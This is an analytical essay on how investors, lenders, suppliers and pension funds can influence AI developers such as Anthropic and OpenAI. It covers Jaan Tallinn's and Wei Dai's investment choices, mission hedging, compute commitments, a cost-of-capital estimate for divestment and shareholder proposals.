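The new money could still give Gulf governments some influence. Anthropic has a reason to avoid offending an investor who might provide another few billion dollars next year, whether or not that investor can vote. Buyers of FTX's shares had less of this influence because their money went to FTX's estate rather than to Anthropic.

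Safety-minded investors could not easily have replaced the Gulf funds. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in total, less than 1 percent of what the company raised in September 2025. An investor of that size may be important to a new company but can't fund one that raises tens of billions of dollars.

### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the internet telephone company Skype, has tried to keep shares in AI start-ups away from less cautious investors by buying the shares himself. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

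Tallinn did not take a seat on Anthropic's board, but he argued that Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, should have one. Muehlhauser joined the board and left it in 2024. Tallinn had mixed feelings about the investment even at the start. He was glad to see a company focused on safety, but he thought another developer would add to the competition and speed up AI.

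By 2023, Tallinn believed the strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised the letter. Anthropic replied that it does not sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, and said it had held back its Claude chatbot to deal with safety concerns. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough, so they might well have delayed Claude whoever owned the shares.

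Tallinn's earlier investment in DeepMind ended differently. He was an early backer and board member, but Google bought the whole company in 2014. A full takeover like this gives the buyer control and leaves the former shareholders with no further say. A cautious early investor can therefore help a company grow, and a much larger one may then buy it.

### Why Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money and decision theory, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He put the company's value then at $1 billion. In 2025, he and Tallinn explained their choices in online discussions.

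Dai's main reason against investing was that it would signal approval. He did not think starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, and he doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. The company had invited several people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities to invest, and he suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

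Dai had considered whether Anthropic might want investors like him to hold it to account. As he remembered the offer, however, they would have invested through a special purpose vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for being particularly worried about AI. Anthropic explained that this arrangement was common for start-ups, but Dai pointed out that some vehicles let investors direct their own share of the vote. If he remembered correctly, his refusal gave no votes to anyone less cautious, because he would never have had any.

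Tallinn accepted that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without investors like him, venture capital funds would probably have financed Anthropic from the start. He believed the founders had wanted to limit the influence of investors who cared mainly about profit. He also said that his donations to AI safety grow with his wealth and are needed more if AI advances quickly.

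One critic replied that early investors are much harder to replace than later ones. The critic said that many of Anthropic's first employees had joined because people they trusted on safety seemed to endorse it, and that this accounted for much of the company's value. Tallinn thought investors trusted on safety might have helped with recruitment, but he wasn't sure. A venture capital fund could have supplied the same money, but it probably couldn't have reassured a safety researcher deciding whether to join.

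Another participant suggested that Dai could have invested and publicly stated his doubts. The critic thought this was unrealistic, because companies tend to shut investors who attack them out of later funding rounds. The investor's endorsement and the pressure to stay quiet could both affect AI safety, even if the shares carry no votes.

### Judging one investment or a shared policy

Tallinn conceded that his argument looks weaker if he treats the decision as a policy for many similar investors. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's first round, had made similar choices to his.

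Suppose a new AI company needs $100 million, and ten safety-minded investors are ready to provide $10 million each. Venture capital funds would provide up to $80 million if there were room:

one investor refuses: $90 million + $10 million from venture funds = $100 million

all ten refuse: $0 + $80 million from venture funds = $80 million

Each investor can truthfully say that the company would have raised the full amount without them. But if all ten invest for that reason, the company gets $20 million it would otherwise have lacked. Their investment also keeps out venture funds that may care less about safety. Refusing together would be better only if losing the $20 million slowed the company enough to outweigh having less cautious owners.

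Tallinn called this way of thinking "functional decision theory", in which a person chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Under this theory, he should compare the two totals above if the other nine investors would reason exactly as he does, but consider only his own $10 million if their choices would be the same whatever he did.

Dai had reached the opposite decision about investing, but he did not use this theory to defend it. He thinks people's decisions rarely depend on each other in the way the theory requires. People differ in how much risk they accept, what they believe about AI and how much they trust a company's founders, so hardly anyone reasons exactly as Tallinn does. He relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

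The investors could also influence each other in more familiar ways, such as talking, making a public pledge or following somebody they respect. Tallinn discussed the ethics of investing with two well-known critics of AI development around the time of his decision, and the discussions gave him pause. Members of a small group who know each other don't need an unusual theory of choice to agree not to fund a company. Such an agreement is much harder to organise among the millions of people who can buy a listed company's shares, and in that case the single investor's calculation is usually right.

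### Holding AI shares to pay for safety work

Tallinn's remark that his donations are needed more when AI advances quickly is an argument for mission hedging. It depends on when the money arrives as well as how much there is:

expected good = average over outcomes of (money available × good done per dollar)

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar given to safety research does twice as much good if progress is fast. AI shares turn $1 into $3 if progress is fast and 50 cents if it is slow, while an ordinary fund turns $1 into $1.75 either way. The average return is the same. If a dollar given during slow progress does one unit of good, the two investments compare as follows:

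AI shares: 0.5 × 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.25

ordinary fund: 0.5 × 1.75 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.75 × 1 = 2.63

The AI shares do about 24 percent more good, whether or not they carry votes. But buying new shares, as Tallinn did, also helps the company grow, and the harm from that could outweigh the benefit.

The advantage disappears if the shares don't follow AI progress closely. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* tested this with data available in early 2022. It estimated that the returns on a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation with AI progress of 0.3 at best, where 1 would mean the two moved exactly together. Returns on an index of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks. The figure for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 0.15, so chip shares were barely a better hedge than the wider market.

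Under most of the essay's assumptions, donors did better to buy a diversified portfolio, partly with borrowed money, than to hold AI shares as a hedge. In the version of the model where wealth grows until AI transforms the world, the hedge was not the better choice under any plausible figures. These estimates may understate how well shares in today's companies would work as a hedge. In early 2022, AI was a small part of the business of firms like Google, and investors had few ways to buy shares in a company that worked mainly on AI. A stake in Anthropic is a much more direct bet on AI, but Anthropic could fall behind even if AI advances quickly.

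*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that donations are needed most if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in that case. In its example, if a dollar does twice as much good when AI shares fall to 50 cents, the shares do only 2 units of good, compared with 2.63 for an ordinary fund. The essay also includes the counterargument that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected, which would make safety work less urgent. Donors don't know which kind of crash they would face, so they can't be sure that AI shares are a hedge.

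These investors also have to be able to sell their shares in time. Tallinn said in 2025 that his difficulty in selling private shares greatly limited his giving, and that his plan would not work well if powerful AI arrived very soon. A grant fund he supports increased its listed grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but these covered only about half of his donations. He said cryptocurrency prices also affected how much he could give. So the growth in his donations up to then doesn't show that profits from Anthropic were paying for safety work.

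Anthropic's employees faced the same problem. In February 2026, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, its first such offer, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The November listing should make selling easier, though early shareholders often have to wait months after a listing before they can sell freely.

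Many safety donors would then have much of their wealth in a single company. If Anthropic does very well, they will all have more to give at the same time, and each extra dollar will probably do less good because other donors will already have paid for the best projects. Even a donor who thinks AI companies will keep growing therefore has a reason to sell some Anthropic shares and buy other investments.

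Bias is harder to measure. A fortune in AI shares gives a donor a reason to dislike laws that slow the industry. One Anthropic employee wrote that this didn't seem to affect their own decisions when they argued for costly safety measures, but people are poor judges of their own bias. Selling personal shares may not remove the bias either, since the causes a donor supports could still depend on other people's Anthropic wealth. Dai had avoided the problem by never investing, and he said he did not regret missing a several-hundredfold gain. He found it hard to identify projects he was confident would do more good than harm, and for somebody with that doubt, the prospect of larger donations is a weak reason to own shares.

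### A board seat without shares

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, bought influence over OpenAI with a grant. In 2017, it gave OpenAI, then a non-profit with no shares to sell, $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself.

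A seat on OpenAI's small board gave Karnofsky far more power than $30 million would buy in most large companies. At Microsoft, a $30 million holding would carry a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the votes. OpenAI also had no shareholders, so nobody could sell Karnofsky's influence. But the grant did not give Open Philanthropy lasting control, because OpenAI's directors chose their own successors.

In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The grant may have influenced how OpenAI designed the new company or how much it spent on safety, but it did not keep OpenAI from becoming a large commercial developer. Critics argue that the grant also gave OpenAI the kind of endorsement that Dai later refused to give Anthropic. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded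 Anthropic.

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board later that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, and no shareholder could outvote them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

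## New capital and shareholder pressure at AI firms

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales after fees, according to Zinner. It has promised to spend several times that amount, mostly on computing. It therefore depends on investors, lenders and suppliers to help it pay, and some of the most important of them have no shareholder votes.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

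The largest published total is $900.9 billion, which covers everything Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites the version of the prospectus that the company filed on November 10. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

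Other published totals are lower because they count fewer commitments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted only the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers whether or not it uses their computers: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of future commitments to between $125 billion and $150 billion for capacity that will arrive from 2028 to 2031. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe the $417 billion as leases, so Forlini's total probably leaves out the minimum payments. Adding them gives

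$417 billion + $125 to $150 billion + $276 billion = $818 to $843 billion

This sum is close to the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz took from the first version of the prospectus. Smaller contracts and later additions could account for the gap of $58 billion to $83 billion. The sum is approximate because some of the leases may overlap with the minimum payments.

Some of the money may never be paid. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments came with a right to cancel or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing or a building. Nearly all of that amount would fall due after September 2027.

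Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the share sales added $117 billion. The total, roughly $248 billion, was three and a half times what Anthropic owed over the next 12 months, but only a little over half of what it has to pay by the end of 2030. The rest must come from customers or new investors. Revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 58 percent of it went to computing costs. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short.

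These contracts make it expensive to slow down. Suppose Anthropic's directors decided to stop training larger models for a year because they thought the next one would be dangerous. The company would still owe its minimum payments even if it used less computing capacity, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. It could use the spare capacity for safety research, but it might lose customers to rivals that kept going, and then struggle to pay. Any owner, however cautious, would face the same bills. So the contracts may limit what Anthropic does more than a change of shareholders would.

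### Suppliers that are also investors and lenders

Several companies that sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic also buy its shares or lend to it. The terms below come from Sean's and Zinner's articles and from Rijo:

| Supplier | What it sells to Anthropic | Money it provides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of computing by July 2033 | $10 billion of shares in November 2026; up to $10 billion more | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts |
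| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion of computing by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Broadcom | Leased chips | About $1 billion of shares; up to $42 billion of loans | The loans can only pay Anthropic's chip rent |
| AMD | Chips | $2.5 billion of shares; up to $2.5 billion more | Delivery and use of its chips |

Google's and AMD's purchases in November mostly brought forward money they had already promised. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and its $10 billion purchase halved that commitment. AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise of $5 billion. So $12.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale was not new money, although Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions to get it.

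Broadcom's loans work differently from an ordinary bank loan. Anthropic never receives cash. It gives Broadcom a promise to pay later in place of the quarterly rent, and Broadcom adds interest of 9 percent a year to the debt:

debt = original loan × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)^number of quarters

If Anthropic borrowed $1 billion this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. Loans made during the contract's "breach period" carry a 13 percent rate, so the debt would grow to about $1.90 billion.

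Amazon and Google were also two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders after the offering. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, before counting the extra shares the banks bought. Amazon can waive the 12 percent cap in its contract. Amazon's and Google's shares have no vote on ordinary matters, so the two companies' influence comes mainly from their contracts.

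Losing a supplier could hurt Anthropic far more than losing a shareholder, because it might have to train fewer models or turn customers away until it found a new supplier. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029 on computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. That comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. From early 2027, either company can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Elon Musk could take away a large part of a competitor's computing capacity without owning any shares in it. SpaceX would also lose a large source of revenue, since a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

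A supplier can also set rules for how its customers behave. Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud services after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. Microsoft relied on its terms of service and needed no shareholder vote. In principle, it could make safety tests a condition of selling computing capacity to AI developers.

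Suppliers have little financial reason to do that, because they earn more when developers grow, and the conditions on Google's and Amazon's funding also reward growth. But Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Lenders to the data centres

The companies that build data centres for AI developers may be the weakest point in this chain of finance. Anthropic warned investors in its November 2 filing that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips and develop sites. If those lenders withdraw or charge more, the capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. One supplier, Nscale, has promised only to use its "best efforts" to find the money. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with another, Lambda, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building.

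In October 2026, Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies with little revenue apart from AI data centres. He had a reason to exaggerate, because SpaceX competes with those companies to sell computing capacity. But if he was even partly right, those companies are far more like the coal companies that struggled when banks stopped lending than like Anthropic. A safety-minded lender that refused them money could delay a data centre, at least until another lender stepped in.

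Developers themselves seem much less vulnerable. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for the most advanced AI.

### New money at OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI needs money on a similar scale, but as a private company it has published less about its contracts. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nukta. Investors got about 14 percent of the company in that deal, while the new shares Anthropic sold in November made up about 8 percent of its value of roughly $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

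AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts at OpenAI and $671.5 billion at Anthropic. These totals use each contract's face value, including amounts that are only upper limits, so neither is directly comparable with the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's prospectus. Oracle, with roughly $300 billion, and Microsoft, with $250 billion, account for about three-quarters of OpenAI's total. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable except in cases such as a serious breach by the supplier. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if it slowed down.

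Even a very profitable company may now want new shareholders' money for AI. Alphabet planned to sell $80 billion of new shares in 2026, equal to about 2 percent of its market value that November. The Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B* reports that Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion of them, half voting Class A shares and half non-voting Class C. Berkshire's purchase suggests that Alphabet could easily have replaced an investor who refused to buy.

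### How easily Anthropic could replace an investor

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* that investors placed orders for nearly $500 billion of stock in Anthropic's public offering. About $400 billion came from institutions and close to $100 billion from individuals. At the time, Anthropic planned to sell at most $64.35 billion.

The orders overstate demand because they were not binding, and fund managers ask for more shares than they want, expecting to get only some of them. The banks' next decisions are better evidence of demand. They raised the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million and set the price at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. They then bought another 147 million shares under an option, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion.

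If only a quarter of the orders were genuine at $83, demand would still have been $125 billion. Investors who wanted $30 billion of the shares could have refused to buy on safety grounds, and Anthropic could still have sold every share at that price. The banks might have chosen a slightly lower price without them, but the company would have lost little. This may not hold in a downturn, when each investor who stays away is harder to replace.

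Investors who divest will probably be replaced by ordinary asset managers rather than people who want AI to be reckless. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, says that it and the asset manager Capital Group were among the co-leaders of Anthropic's last private funding round. Fidelity and Baillie Gifford also invested. Index funds will probably follow. A newly listed company must trade for 12 months before it can join the S&P 500. If Anthropic joins in late 2027 or later, funds that track the index will buy its shares automatically.

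### The cost-of-capital formula with AI inputs

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a boycott of AI shares would raise AI companies' cost of capital. The figures here are illustrative, not a forecast, and use the original calculation's risk premium of 6 percent.

For AI companies' share of the market, a sourced starting point is what large pension funds own. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* gives figures for the ten American public funds most exposed to AI-related companies in June 2026. Together, they had about 12 percent of their assets in those companies. The correlation between AI shares and the rest of the market is the least certain input, so the first version borrows the 0.93 that Berk and van Binsbergen measured between dirty and clean companies. If safety-minded investors held 2 percent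 of all wealth and sold every AI share, the result would be

6% × (2 ÷ 98) × 0.12 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.002%

or about 0.2 basis points.

This estimate may be too low. The pension funds' assets include bonds and property, so AI companies probably make up more than 12 percent of the stock market. AI shares could also move more independently of other shares than dirty companies' shares do. The second version therefore assumes that AI companies make up 40 percent of the stock market and that their shares have a correlation of 0.7 with other shares. These two numbers don't come from data and are chosen to show what happens if the effect is large. The table also gives the extra annual return investors would expect on the $117 billion Anthropic raised.

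| Safety-minded share of wealth | Borrowed inputs | Extra return a year | High-effect inputs | Extra return a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.01 basis points | $0.1 million | 0.12 basis points | $1.4 million |
| 2 percent | 0.2 basis points | $2.3 million | 2.5 basis points | $29 million |
| 20 percent | 2.4 basis points | $28 million | 31 basis points | $358 million |

Anthropic's computing cost about $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the largest figure in the table would pay for a little over three days of it. The first row is probably the closest to reality, because investors who would give up AI shares over safety are presumably a much smaller group than the ethical investors whom Berk and van Binsbergen put at 2 percent.

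The formula suits a company like Alphabet much better than a large private developer. It assumes that many investors each own a small share of everything and can buy a little more at any time. OpenAI sells new shares privately, in blocks that can be worth billions of dollars. A buyer of a block that size takes on a lot of risk from one company and would want a higher return than the formula allows. If one of a few possible buyers refused, OpenAI might have to offer the others much better terms, but if several were already waiting, it could replace that buyer at the same price. The formula also leaves out chips, credit and contract conditions, which may matter more to a private developer than the price of its shares.

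### What shareholders are asking for

An investor who keeps AI shares can question the company through shareholder proposals, but the proposals most likely to win votes may have little to do with safety. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals that the American shareholder group has filed for the 2027 annual meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The group is asking each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much it would need for a competitive return on its investment. SOC says none of the four publishes either figure, despite spending a combined hundreds of billions of dollars.

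SOC acknowledges that AI developers say AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the case for these proposals is financial. A financial argument could help them win support from the big index fund managers, as it did for the campaign at Exxon. If the reports showed that data centres earned poor returns, shareholders might press for fewer of them, which would slow AI development for reasons unrelated to safety. If the reports showed good returns, the same shareholders could demand more spending.

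The official result of such a vote can hide how outside shareholders felt. Analysts often work out support without the insiders, meaning founders and executives:

outside support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes − insiders' votes)

A proposal that gets 20 percent of the total vote at Meta has won 51 percent of the outside votes (20 ÷ 39), if Mark Zuckerberg casts his 61 percent against it and everybody else votes. On the same assumptions, a proposal needs nearly 25 percent of the total to win half of the outside votes at Alphabet, where the founders hold slightly more than half of all votes, and about 45 percent at Amazon. A 20 percent result would therefore embarrass Meta's managers, because most other shareholders had voted against them, but would be a comfortable win for Amazon's.

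Nvidia's managers have no such protection, since no shareholder is close to a majority. SOC told Nvidia's board in a letter of November 20, 2026, that its "long-term complacency" could not continue, and called for significant changes to its structure and practices. If the board ignores the letter, SOC could try to persuade other shareholders to vote against some directors.

SOC also tried to stop new money from reaching Anthropic. In October 2026, it asked Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan to postpone the company's listing, and in November it urged pension funds to be cautious about buying. All three banks still took part in the sale, and two of them led it, according to Anthropic. Orders were worth several times the shares on offer, so the banks had little reason to wait.

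Some investors want to do more about AI but have few established ways to do it. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), a study by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on 60 interviews and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. At the roundtables, investors discussed what they could realistically achieve and what would help them do it. The initiative wants to start a debate because it thinks researchers and officials working on AI governance have paid little attention to investors.

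Most of the participants worked in stewardship teams, which vote shares and talk to companies, and most dealt with listed shares. They are well placed to explain how engagement works in practice, but they are less likely to conclude that it doesn't work. Their experience also may not apply to OpenAI, which is still private, or to the lenders behind the data centres.

### Pension funds that invest through venture capital

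Pension funds can own part of a private AI developer without choosing it. Empower, a research group, found that at least 182 pension funds had invested in companies developing what it calls high-risk AI. Of these, 79 were public and 103 private, and they manage retirement savings for teachers, nurses and firefighters, among others. The Business and Human Rights Centre, one of Empower's partners, published the findings.

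"High-risk" here refers to military uses. Empower identified 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that were developing, marketing or positioning generative AI for armed forces. The count of pension funds therefore doesn't measure how many have backed companies that might lose control of a powerful model, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would fit both descriptions. It also doesn't measure how much each fund invested, and some stakes could be tiny.

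Many of these investments pass through venture capital funds. The fund's managers usually put in less than 5 percent of the money and make all the decisions, while pension funds and other outside investors put in most of the rest. A teachers' pension fund that invests this way has no vote at OpenAI. If it sold its stake in the venture fund, the same managers would still control the same OpenAI shares, so the sale would not make OpenAI's owners less cautious.

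Open MIC, another partner in the research, describes all 32 companies as privately held, though Anthropic has since listed. Investors generally can't file shareholder proposals at a private company. The Business and Human Rights Centre recommends that pension funds set conditions before they commit money, such as requiring venture capital managers to check for human rights risks and report on military uses. Pension funds already negotiate fees and lists of banned investments at that stage. A manager with plenty of other investors could turn away a fund that asked for too much, so managers would be more likely to accept the conditions if several large funds asked for the same ones.

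### Selling to spread risk and selling over safety

A pension fund might sell AI shares simply because it owns too many of them. The Equable Institute estimates that the 25 largest American public funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, Chief Investment Officer reports. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up 63 percent of that. Most of the money is probably there because the funds copy market indexes, which give a company more weight as its value rises. CalPERS alone had $65.2 billion in AI-related companies, or 10.4 percent of its assets.

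Colorado's public pension fund had the highest proportion, at 18.7 percent, or $14.3 billion. If its trustees set a limit of 15 percent, they would have to sell about $2.8 billion of shares. The shares and their votes would go to the same kind of buyers as if the fund had sold in protest, but the companies would have no reason to change. The fund would probably sell shares in careful and careless companies alike, and it would buy them back if prices fell far enough.

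A fund that sells its shares over safety concerns can say what would persuade it to reinvest, such as outside testing of new models. A headline about a pension fund "cutting AI" is poor evidence that the fund was concerned about safety unless the fund explains why it sold.

Ethical objections to technology shares don't always concern AI safety. The Business and Human Rights Centre says major pension funds in Norway and Switzerland have sold shares in technology companies that serve the defence industry, such as Palantir. Those funds objected to how armed forces use the technology. A developer could satisfy them by turning down military contracts and still build more powerful models as fast as before.
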